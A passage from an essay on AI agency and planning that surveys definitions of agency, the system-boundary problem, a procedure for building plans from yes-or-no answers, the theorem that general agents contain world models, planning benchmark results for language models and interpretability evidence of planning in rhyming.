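| Chat model, one answer | Often | Unknown | Only if it picks answers for their effects | Depends on what the prompt reveals |
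| Same model in a scaffold | Yes | Unknown | Often | Yes, for effects it can observe |

Utility maximisation has no column because, without some restriction on the utility function, every system passes.

The bacterium adjusts its behaviour all the time, but always by the same rule. If the food became poisonous, it would keep swimming toward it, and only natural selection could change the rule. The route planner is also a mixed case, but for a different reason. It displays another route if roads close and the map is up to date, but carries on as before if travellers start misreading the display.

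Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, count even simpler cases as agents of a limited kind. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might trace the same path in a current, but nothing in the grain directs its movement toward a result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that biologists have explained similar behaviour in bacteria without mentioning intentions or representations. A sceptic could cite this to deny that the larva is an agent, but such an explanation does not rule out a goal. Engineers can explain every move of a chess program by its circuits, even though the program plays to win.

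Either way, these cases support what the self-driving car already showed, that an agent need not be broadly intelligent. If the bacterium counts, agency takes almost no intelligence. If only stricter accounts will do, a mouse passes the causal test and AlphaZero plans agentically, and neither could advise anyone on medicine. (A system at the top of all six of Ngo's scales might be an exception.)

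Chai and Railton argue that intelligence in nature had to evolve together with agency, since organisms learn by acting and finding that the results differ from what they expected. This is a good explanation of how animals became intelligent, but it is weaker evidence about machines, which can learn from text that other agents have written. Chai and Railton also note that people don't usually count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an agent.

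### Where the system begins and ends

Suppose a traveller asks a language model to get them onto a morning flight. If the model is called only once, it writes an instruction to book the 9:40. The flight is full, but the model doesn't receive that information, so it does nothing more. In a scaffold, the surrounding program tries the booking and passes the error back to the model, which then writes an instruction to book the 11:15. The model passes the causal test for this setback only with the scaffold, although its parameters are the same in both cases.

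Whether something is an agent can therefore depend on how much of it one counts as the system, which is the boundary problem. The scaffold alone does not supply the agency, because a scaffold around a weak model would just repeat the failed booking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* states more generally that the surrounding software is necessary but not sufficient for a competent agent, because goal-driven performance also depends on the model. The model alone does not supply the agency either. Anyone could have typed in the error message by hand and received the same good reply, but that person would have been doing the scaffold's job.

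Similar puzzles existed long before language models. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of themselves or of their surroundings, depending on what they are doing. Language models add new versions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates for the individual in a conversation. One is the model itself, but it stays the same while conversations develop. Another is the hardware running it, but many machines may handle parts of one conversation. A third, which the paper argues for, is the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. A fourth, which the philosopher David Chalmers favours, is the whole thread, even when the service switches to a different model halfway through.

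In practice, the choice of system boundary should depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to install a booking assistant should test the model and scaffold together, because the combination will spend the money. A laboratory about to release a model should also ask which scaffolds other people might put around it. Tests within one boundary don't justify conclusions about another, yet testers draw such conclusions when they rely on the scaffold-generalization that *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* criticises.

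### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues turn the boundary problem into a general argument. They take a standard definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that an observer has to make an arbitrary choice before applying any of these conditions:

- The boundary of a thermostat might or might not include the heater.
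- Whether a system is the source of its action depends on which causes the observer puts in the model, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.
- A thermostat stuck at 20° can count as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, unless some further principle rules out goals of that kind.
- A fixed rule is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of the rule does. (This is exactly why the bacterium is hard to classify.)

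They conclude that agency exists only relative to a "reference frame", meaning a set of such choices. They call the argument philosophical and offer no formal proof.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about goals. They criticise a measure that scores a mouse as goal-directed to the extent that "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves well. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. Even if there is cheese, the mouse might want this piece, any cheese at all, or just not to be hungry. (A later measure does separate willingness from ability, as they acknowledge.)

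They also tested whether researchers could identify a network's goal from its parameters. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the parameters which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the fact that many different arrangements of parameters can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about agents, though, because a network that sorts points into two groups hardly pursues anything, and a better method might have succeeded.

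A judgement can be relative to a frame and still be objective. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but there is a right answer for each. Similarly, whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves is a matter of fact once someone has fixed the boundary and the list of variables. Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing them by predictive or explanatory power, which would rule out the bottle cap's trivial goal. One more trial, such as one where the mouse is fed first, can in principle distinguish any two goals that would lead the mouse to behave differently. Which goal the mouse has makes no practical difference if both would always lead to the same behaviour.

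The reply is limited because testers cannot run every trial, especially with a dangerous system. So they may be unable to tell which of two goals a real machine has before the difference matters. For this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations. They don't object to using measures of goal-directedness as heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

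### Whether language models are agents

A common argument against agency in language models is that they only compute probabilities for the next piece of text. Keshet's version, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), is that a model's operation consists entirely of learned mappings from inputs to probabilities. Keshet argues that drawing one continuation at random from those probabilities adds variety but no choice, and that any meaning in the output comes from people.

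Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call one form of this reasoning the "redescription fallacy": inferring that a model only predicts text because developers first trained it to do so. Developers later train models for other purposes, and the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. By the same reasoning, animals would do nothing but reproduce. Rejecting this argument against agency doesn't show that models have it. Keshet's main concern is also moral responsibility, which he thinks requires standing behind one's commitments. Even if he is right, it remains an open question whether models pursue outcomes, since a chess program does so without making any commitments.

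A different argument is that a model's goals are never its own. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports criticism that current systems lack any goal-directedness independent of their prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, find that language models do not meet the conditions for autonomous agency, partly because they do not generate their own norms. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares a model playing a deceitful character to a person reading out a misleading script, where the listener is deceived but the strategy belongs to the scriptwriter.

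A goal that someone else gives a system can organise its behaviour as thoroughly as a goal of its own, as Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi suggests. The passenger sets the destination, but the car still has to find the way, avoid accidents and deal with road closures. Where the goal came from does matter for control, because people can remove a goal that exists only in the prompt by changing the prompt, whereas a goal instilled by training may remain.

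In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They divide this into whether a model represents the world internally and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for internal representation is strong. One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the contents of all 64 squares from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. They think it is an open question whether models have stable dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests plans of action, but not decisively, and the crucial issue is whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation.

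Goldstein and Levinstein contrast their approach with that of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who infer that models have beliefs and desires directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions. This inference is close to the identity claim, and it is too hasty, because the route planner also answers questions and makes suggestions. More varied answers are better evidence of beliefs, but they show a desire only if the model would have answered differently had its answers led to different outcomes.

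*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that carrying out long tasks with tools is not agency in the stronger sense it defends, though such tasks give researchers a longer stretch of behaviour to examine. These doubts concern demanding kinds of agency. A model that books something else when its scaffold reports a failed booking is already an agent to some degree by the causal test.

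### How an agent differs from a question-answering model

Despite all the disagreement, most of the definitions imply some of the same differences between an agent and a system that only answers questions.

An agent's outputs depend on the consequences it expects them to have. If it is told that the traveller reverses every instruction, it changes the instructions. Carlsmith and Kenton et al. both require this of agents, in different words, and Ngo calls it consequentialism. A question-answering model can describe consequences in great detail and still choose its answers only for their correctness.

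An agent also keeps pursuing its goal across steps, as the car did when it kept the same destination after the ring road closed. A question-answering model starts afresh with each query unless someone supplies the earlier ones. Not every account requires persistence, and Carlsmith allows planning in pursuit of a single action. But without persistence, a goal can guide only one output at a time.

Finally, when an agent detects that a result differs from its goal, it tries something else, as the bacterium does by tumbling. Ngo calls this flexibility. Like the route planner, a question-answering model responds to a bad result only if someone asks again.

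These properties can occur separately. A thermostat keeps correcting the temperature without weighing consequences. A chat model that chooses the wording of a single answer for its effect on the reader would be weighing consequences, even if it did nothing afterwards.

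## How answers to planning questions can be turned into a plan

According to the planning claim, a question-answering model is planning if the questions are about how to reach goals, although it stops after each answer. The strongest formal argument for this is a short procedure that turns correct answers into a complete plan, even if every answer is only "yes" or "no".

### From yes and no to a shortest plan

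A classical planning problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to one known next state, $f(s,a)$. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For a traveller in a city, the states are junctions and the actions are turns.

Suppose a system correctly answers one kind of question: is there a way to reach the goal from state $s$ within $k$ steps? Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, uses this question, asked about the starting state, to study how hard it is to find the shortest plan. Someone who wants a plan can then proceed as follows:

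1. Find the smallest $k$ that gets a yes for the starting state. This is the length of the shortest plan.
2. For each available action, work out the next state and ask whether the goal is within $k-1$ steps of it. Take the first action that gets a yes.
3. Reduce $k$ by one and repeat step 2 from the new state, until $k$ is zero.

The procedure can't get stuck. After the first action of a shortest plan, the rest of that plan reaches the goal in $k-1$ steps, so the answer must be yes for at least one action. The number of remaining steps falls by one each time, so the procedure reaches the goal in as many steps as the shortest plan has.

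Without the step bound, it can go in circles. Suppose the traveller starts at junction A, junction B is one street away, the airport is one street beyond B, and all the streets are two-way. At B, the traveller asks whether there is any way to the airport from A. The correct answer is yes, so the traveller may go back to A, get a yes for B, and shuttle between the two for ever. With the bound, the traveller has one step left at B and asks whether A is within zero steps of the airport, which gets a no. In a city where every junction connects to every other, the unbounded question always gets a yes, so the answers give no direction at all. (The traveller could instead ask whether there is a way that avoids every junction already visited. This leads to the airport eventually, but perhaps by a very long route.)

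Suppose there are four actions in every state and the shortest plan has ten steps. Choosing an action takes at most three questions, because if three actions fail, the fourth must be right. The construction phase therefore takes at most 30 questions. Finding $k$ beforehand takes another eight if the traveller tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and then narrows down the range from 9 to 16.

If each answer is independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all 30 are right is

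$$0.99^{30} \approx 0.74.$$

A system that is almost always right about single questions would therefore give at least one wrong answer in about a quarter of such plans. Asking about the fourth action as well would catch some of these errors, because if the system answers no for all four actions, at least one of its answers so far must be wrong.

Repeating each question also helps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a vote that continues until one answer is $m$ ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

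$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of two, all 30 answers are right about 99.7% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that the system makes every time, and real errors are often like this.

### Rating actions instead

The traveller could also ask, "How good is this action?" In reinforcement learning, the usual measure is the action value $Q(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a single goal, the equation for action values given by Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, is

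$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,r(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $r(s')$ is the reward for arriving there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states the action might lead to. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Always taking the highest-rated action is an optimal policy. Each rating includes the value of the best possible continuation, so the highest rating in a state is the most anyone can expect to get from there. Taking the highest-rated action in that state and in every later one achieves this expected value.

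In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, the ratings depend only on the distance to the exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that begins a ten-step route has a value of $0.9^9$, or 0.387. A wrong turn that makes the route twelve steps long has a value of $0.9^{11}$, or 0.314. Like the step bound, the discount keeps the traveller from going in circles. If $\gamma$ were 1, both actions would have a value of 1, and the traveller could again do so.

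The ratings provide a policy, so a robot that slips on ice and lands in the wrong square can still use them. But whoever rates an action must assume that good choices will follow it. Someone who rated actions only by their next reward would never climb the slide in Legg and Hutter's example.

| Question asked at each step | Most questions for the ten-step plan | What the answers give |
|---|---|---|
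| Is there any way to the goal from there? | No limit | Possibly a circle |
| Is there a way within $k-1$ steps? | 30, plus 8 to find $k$ | A shortest plan |
| How good is this action? | 40 | An optimal policy |
| Which action is best? | 10 | An optimal policy |

### How hard the answers are to produce

The procedure takes almost no computation, so nearly all the difficulty of planning lies in producing correct answers. That difficulty depends partly on how the problem is described. A road map lists every junction, and a search can run through the list quickly. Classical planning instead describes a state by a set of conditions that are true or false, such as "block C is on block A", and $n$ conditions have $2^n$ combinations. In Bylander's version of a block-stacking problem, ten blocks take 110 conditions and 900 possible moves. The description fits on a few pages, but the conditions have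 more than $10^{33}$ combinations, most of which are physically impossible.

Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, and that deciding whether one exists within $k$ steps is too. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves all of them. Helmert and Röger (2025) give the same classification for plans within a cost limit in *Planning and Optimization*. The general problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) build on this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

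This result partly supports the planning claim, because a system that always answered the bounded question correctly would have solved a problem about as hard as planning itself. But the result also makes it unlikely that any practical system could answer correctly for every planning problem.

The theorem concerns the worst cases, and many useful problems are much easier. For instance, one can always rearrange a set of blocks by putting them all on the table and building the new stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest way to do this is much harder. For blocks, the limit on the number of steps, which keeps a plan from going in circles, therefore also makes the questions hard to answer.

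A program can even give a correct yes without ever having the whole plan in memory. Bylander describes a procedure that tests whether one state can lead to another within $N$ steps by trying every state as a halfway point and then treating each half in the same way. It stores only one chain of halfway points at a time, about 20 of them for a plan of a million steps. The method would be hopelessly slow, but it shows that a correct answer about a plan need not come from a stored copy of it. (Whether such a program is planning is a separate question.)

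Plans can also be much longer than the questions about them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ discs takes $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. The player never has more than three legal moves at any step, so the yes-or-no procedure needs up to two questions per move, or up to about two million for 20 discs.

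At that length, a system with a 1% error rate will almost certainly fail. Meyerson and colleagues expect it to fail after about a hundred steps. They solved the 20-disc puzzle without a single error by asking language models for one move at a time, discarding suspicious replies and taking votes. By their formula, a model that is right 99% of the time would need a lead of only four votes on each move for a 99% chance of getting every move right. But they were studying execution and took the division into steps as given. The puzzle also has a simple known solution, so a short program can generate all the moves. More generally, a short policy may produce a plan that is far too long to write down.

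### Recovering a world model from an agent

The procedure shows that correct answers are enough to make a plan. In the other direction, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at varied goals with several steps must contain a world model. By this they mean that its policy alone determines an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

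The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state. Given a goal and the history so far, it always picks the same action.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence.
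- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate recovered from the policy. Then, for $n$ greater than 1,

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.75 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible, the error in estimating $P$ is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0065 for goals of depth 10,001. At the greater depth, the error is at most 0.02 even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. For rare events, the error can still be large compared with the probability itself, so an imperfect agent can remain ignorant of unlikely outcomes.

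To recover the probability, an experimenter gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot on ice tries to step to the right and succeeds with probability 0.75, which the experimenter doesn't know. The robot can satisfy the goal in one of two ways:

- Raise its left arm now, then make the step 20 times, with at most $k$ successes.
- Raise its right arm now, then make the step 20 times, with more than $k$ successes.

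The robot has to commit with its first action, so a capable robot raises the arm that matches the more likely result. When $k$ is 14, there is a 62% chance of more than 14 successes, so it raises its right arm. When $k$ is 15, there is a 59% chance of at most 15 successes, so it raises its left. The experimenter increases $k$ until the robot switches arms, then subtracts 0.5 from $k$ and divides by 20. This gives an estimate of 14.5/20, or 0.725, close to the true 0.75. A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, and the error bound allows for this.

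The first action in this test serves as an answer to a question about probabilities. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes this explicit by treating the goals as bets. In that version, the agent may choose partly at random and needs to do well only on average across goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state, and shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. Cifuentes also points out that an agent can meet the goals in the proof by choosing its first action well and then moving at random, since there is no time limit. These goals therefore test what an agent knows about probabilities much more than its skill at pursuing goals.

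Cifuentes also warns that the extension applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent may meet a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such an environment wouldn't need to know how the environment works.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 when the agents had trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 when they had trained on 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. However, the experimenters had built the agents with an explicit world model to plan with. The results are good evidence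 that the extraction can work in a simple environment, but they don't show that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose every goal is to reach some state immediately after the first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model. Suppose a machine has two buttons that do exactly the same thing. Pressing either one is optimal whether the buttons deliver a prize 90% of the time or 1%, so the agent's choice gives no information about the probability. More generally, a short-sighted agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

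Action values can also reveal a world model, but values for a single goal may not be enough. Letcher and colleagues point out that a maze-solver's action values show whether a move leads closer to the exit, but not which square it leads to if several are equally far from the exit. Values for more goals narrow down the possibilities, much as distances from several landmarks fix a position on a map. In their experiments with a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough when moves always worked, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

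They also studied agents trained only to move a simulated arm to certain positions. They extracted a model from the agents' ratings for just four goals, then used it to train nearly optimal policies for moving the arm at a chosen speed, a kind of goal the agents had never pursued. The ratings therefore contained the information needed for the new goals, but the experimenters had to do extra training to produce policies that could act on it.

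Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They changed one detail of a game state at a time and recorded how an agent's estimate of its future reward changed. They conclude that the estimate comes to form a world model after long training. Their method can show that the estimate responds to the right details, but an estimate could do that without predicting the next state, and the maze example shows how much a single set of values can leave out.

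### Information without a disposition

Very little information separates an answer to a planning question from a plan. Anyone with correct answers to the bounded question can construct a shortest plan. Someone who can query a sufficiently capable agent about enough goals can also reconstruct how its environment works and, with enough computing power, could use the reconstruction to answer planning questions about that environment. A defender of the planning claim can therefore say that a perfect question-answering model has all the knowledge a planner has.

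The results do not show that such a model is disposed to reach any goal. In the procedure, the traveller chooses the destination, keeps track of the remaining steps, asks the next question and makes each turn. The answers would still be correct if the traveller gave up halfway, and they would be just as useful to someone with the opposite aim. A bodyguard who wants to keep a client away from the airport can ask the same questions and choose the turns for which the answer is no.

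Richens and colleagues' theorem likewise treats the goal as separate from knowledge of the world. They compare their method with planning, which uses a world model and a goal to find a policy, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Their method uses a policy and its goals to find the world model. In each case, two of the three determine or at least constrain the third, but a world model alone determines neither a goal nor a policy. Its agents pursue whatever goal the experimenter gives them, so the theorem implies nothing about what they would do without one.

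The result from Richens and colleagues also assumes that the agent succeeds. It does not imply that everything with an accurate world model is an agent, and the route planner is a counterexample. It also does not show how an agent uses its world model. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved only that the policy encodes one, not that the agent plans with it.

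## Whether a system that answers planning questions is itself planning

A system can contain an accurate world model and still answer from memory. Whether it is planning therefore depends on how it arrives at its answers, and two systems can reach the same correct answer in very different ways.

### Recall, rules of thumb and search

Suppose a chess player shows a position to three programs, and they all recommend the same rook check. The first has the position and its best move stored in memory. The second follows a rule of thumb, such as "give check when the king has no escape square". The third works out how the opponent could reply to each candidate move, and recommends the check because the alternatives end worse. Only the third program compares possible futures, but the player sees only the recommendation and can't tell which kind of program produced it.

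A table of stored answers can cover a very large number of cases. Chess programmers have compiled tables of perfect play for endings with up to seven pieces, which cover more than 400 trillion positions. The whole game is far too large to tabulate. The computer scientist John Tromp estimates that there are about $5 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions, and a machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need about $10^{28}$ years to list them. A program that plays well from any position must therefore do something other than look up the answer.

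The same argument applies to other planning questions, and it quickly gets stronger as the questions become more varied. Five labelled blocks can be arranged in stacks in 501 ways, which gives about 251,000 pairs of a starting arrangement and a goal. A modest table could hold an answer for every pair, but ten blocks give about $3.5 \times 10^{15}$ pairs.

However, the size of the table is evidence only against recall. Unstacking every block before rebuilding works for a thousand blocks, and someone can follow that rule without comparing two courses of action.

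Rules of thumb can also be accurate about questions that seem to require a plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans without solving them. Counting the parts of the goal that were not yet true gave an average correlation of 0.80 with the correct ranking, where 1 is perfect. A standard estimate, calculated as if no action ever undid anything, reached 0.93, though neither method produces a plan that anyone could follow.

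Real systems often combine the methods. A chess engine may search several moves ahead and then judge the resulting positions by rules of thumb. Still, each method on its own should respond differently to certain changes.

| Method | New problem of a familiar kind | All names scrambled | More time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Fails | Fails, unless the system sees through the disguise | No help |
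| Rules of thumb | Often works | Works if the rules depend on structure, fails if they depend on words | Little help |
| Comparing futures | Works, if the search is not too large | Works, once the system has understood the description | Helps |

### Asking a planner's questions separately

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) breaks planning down into seven kinds of question. Four of them ask whether an action is possible now, what it would change, whether a fact could ever become true, and whether an action could ever become possible. The other three ask whether a plan works, whether it contains unnecessary steps, and what has to happen on every route to the goal. The questions cover 13 domains, including ferries, stacks of blocks and planetary rovers. The researchers generated them from formal descriptions, so the correct answers are provable.

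The scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, averaged 87% on the multiple-choice questions in 2024. It did worst at judging proposed plans, where it scored 63%.

In a side experiment in the same paper, Kokel and colleagues trained a small model, Granite 8B, on questions from eight of the domains. It then correctly answered about 96% of new yes-or-no questions and 93% of new multiple-choice questions in those domains. When asked for complete plans in two of them, it solved 44 of 600 block-stacking problems, up from 24 before training, and 15 of 285 logistics problems, up from 14. So a model can answer nearly every question about the parts of a planning problem and still fail to produce a working plan for more than 90% of the problems.

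This doesn't contradict the procedure that turns correct answers into a shortest plan, because none of the seven questions is about whether the goal is within a certain number of steps, and nobody combined the model's answers into a plan for it. But it shows that a high score on planning questions can overstate a model's ability to plan.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the test, removes the answer options and adds the question "what is the next action that takes us towards the goal?" An answer is correct only if it makes the shortest remaining plan one step shorter. On this question, o1-preview scored 80%, but it scored only 44% when asked to list all the actions possible in the current state.

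A textbook search program would do the reverse, since it has to list the possible actions before it can compare them. The mismatch suggests that o1-preview often recognised a promising action without a systematic search. This evidence is weak, though, because good human players don't list every legal move either, and a list with a single omission scored zero. The researchers also capped most models' output at 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), which probably hurt models that reason at length.

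Some correct answers took little reasoning. One task was to name an action that could never become possible, or to answer "None" if there was no such action. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None" and four relied on the fact that nobody can stack a block on itself or take it off itself.

### Changing the names

Other tests require whole plans. Most of those in *PlanBench* (2022) use Blocksworld, the standard problem of restacking blocks one at a time. GPT-4 did badly on most of *PlanBench*. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on 600 of the *PlanBench* Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps. It also used a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the blocks and moves, and another that replaces the names with random strings. The solutions are the same in every version.

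Before o1, the best model solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and no model reached 5% on the disguised problems of Mystery Blocksworld. Those models must have relied heavily on the familiar words. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random strings. A conventional planner solved all of them, in about an eighth of a second each. o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 longer problems. Given 100 problems with no solution, it wrote a complete but impossible plan for 54.

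A model whose score falls after renaming may still have been planning, because a planner also has to understand the description of the problem, and random strings make this harder. Debnath and colleagues renamed a Blocksworld vocabulary gradually and found that a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused to try. Its extra failures came from malformed actions and actions that were impossible in the current state. Someone who understood the goal but misread the rules would make the same kinds of mistake, so failure after renaming is weaker evidence that a model cannot plan than success is that it can.

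Recent models often succeed at planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, with hundreds of blocks in some problems. The models received formal descriptions and could not use tools. A separate program checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

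| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

By 2026, a general language model could beat the strongest conventional planner in the comparison. Several of the models' plans were more than 200 steps long, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps. Conventional planners still need much less computing power and have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

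Recall can't explain results like these, because the problems were new and far too varied to store. Even with the names scrambled, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised four of the eight domains by their structure. In its written reasoning, for example, it noticed that a puzzle on a grid was the box-pushing game Sokoban. But recognising a domain doesn't seem to have reduced the effect of the scrambling. Gemini solved seven fewer problems in total in the four domains it recognised, the same drop as in the other four.

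Rules of thumb are harder to exclude. The models did best in domains with repetitive action patterns, such as making sandwiches for children with and without allergies. In Blocksworld, Gemini often wrote that it would put all the blocks on the table and then rebuild, a rule that doesn't require comparing possible futures. It was weaker in Sokoban, where one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and solved 15 of the 45 levels, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. The most likely explanation is a mixture of general rules and some search. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning when the names were scrambled, which is consistent with working out the answer, although some of the extra text may have served to keep track of the scrambled names.

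### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a basic limit. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing and Blocksworld. The models had 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost nothing. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made little difference.

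Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments had mostly measured something else. The river crossings with six or more pairs of people had no solution because the boat held only three, but the researchers marked every attempt as a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped on purpose and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs, they almost always succeeded, though there were few trials.

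The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about length is only partly right. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight discs take about 2,550 tokens, while the models were allowed up to 64,000. Lawsen concedes that most of the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they wrongly estimated how much they could write. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached it.

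Neither side's results from the Tower of Hanoi are good evidence about planning. A simple known method determines every move, so writing out the moves tests whether a system can follow that method accurately over many steps, and a failure is a mistake in execution. Writing a program to solve the puzzle is also a poor test, because the solution is a standard textbook exercise that a model can recall.

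The river crossing is more revealing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Lawsen's objection doesn't apply to that crossing, because it has a solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger river crossings in training. If so, the model relied on familiarity where it needed to search. This was a fair criticism of that generation of models, but the later results on new, disguised problems make it doubtful that the limit was as basic as the Apple researchers thought.

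### What happens inside a network

Researchers can also look for plans directly. The most useful experiments change something inside a network and see whether its output changes accordingly, because a network may contain information about the future that it never uses.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Patterns of internal activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model had written any of the second line. A model that improvises would look for a rhyme only when it got to the end of the line.

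The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In each case, the earlier words changed to lead up to the new ending, so the model had chosen the ending first and written the line to fit it. This is a very short plan, but recall of a stored line can't easily explain why the model composed a new one to fit a word the researchers had supplied.

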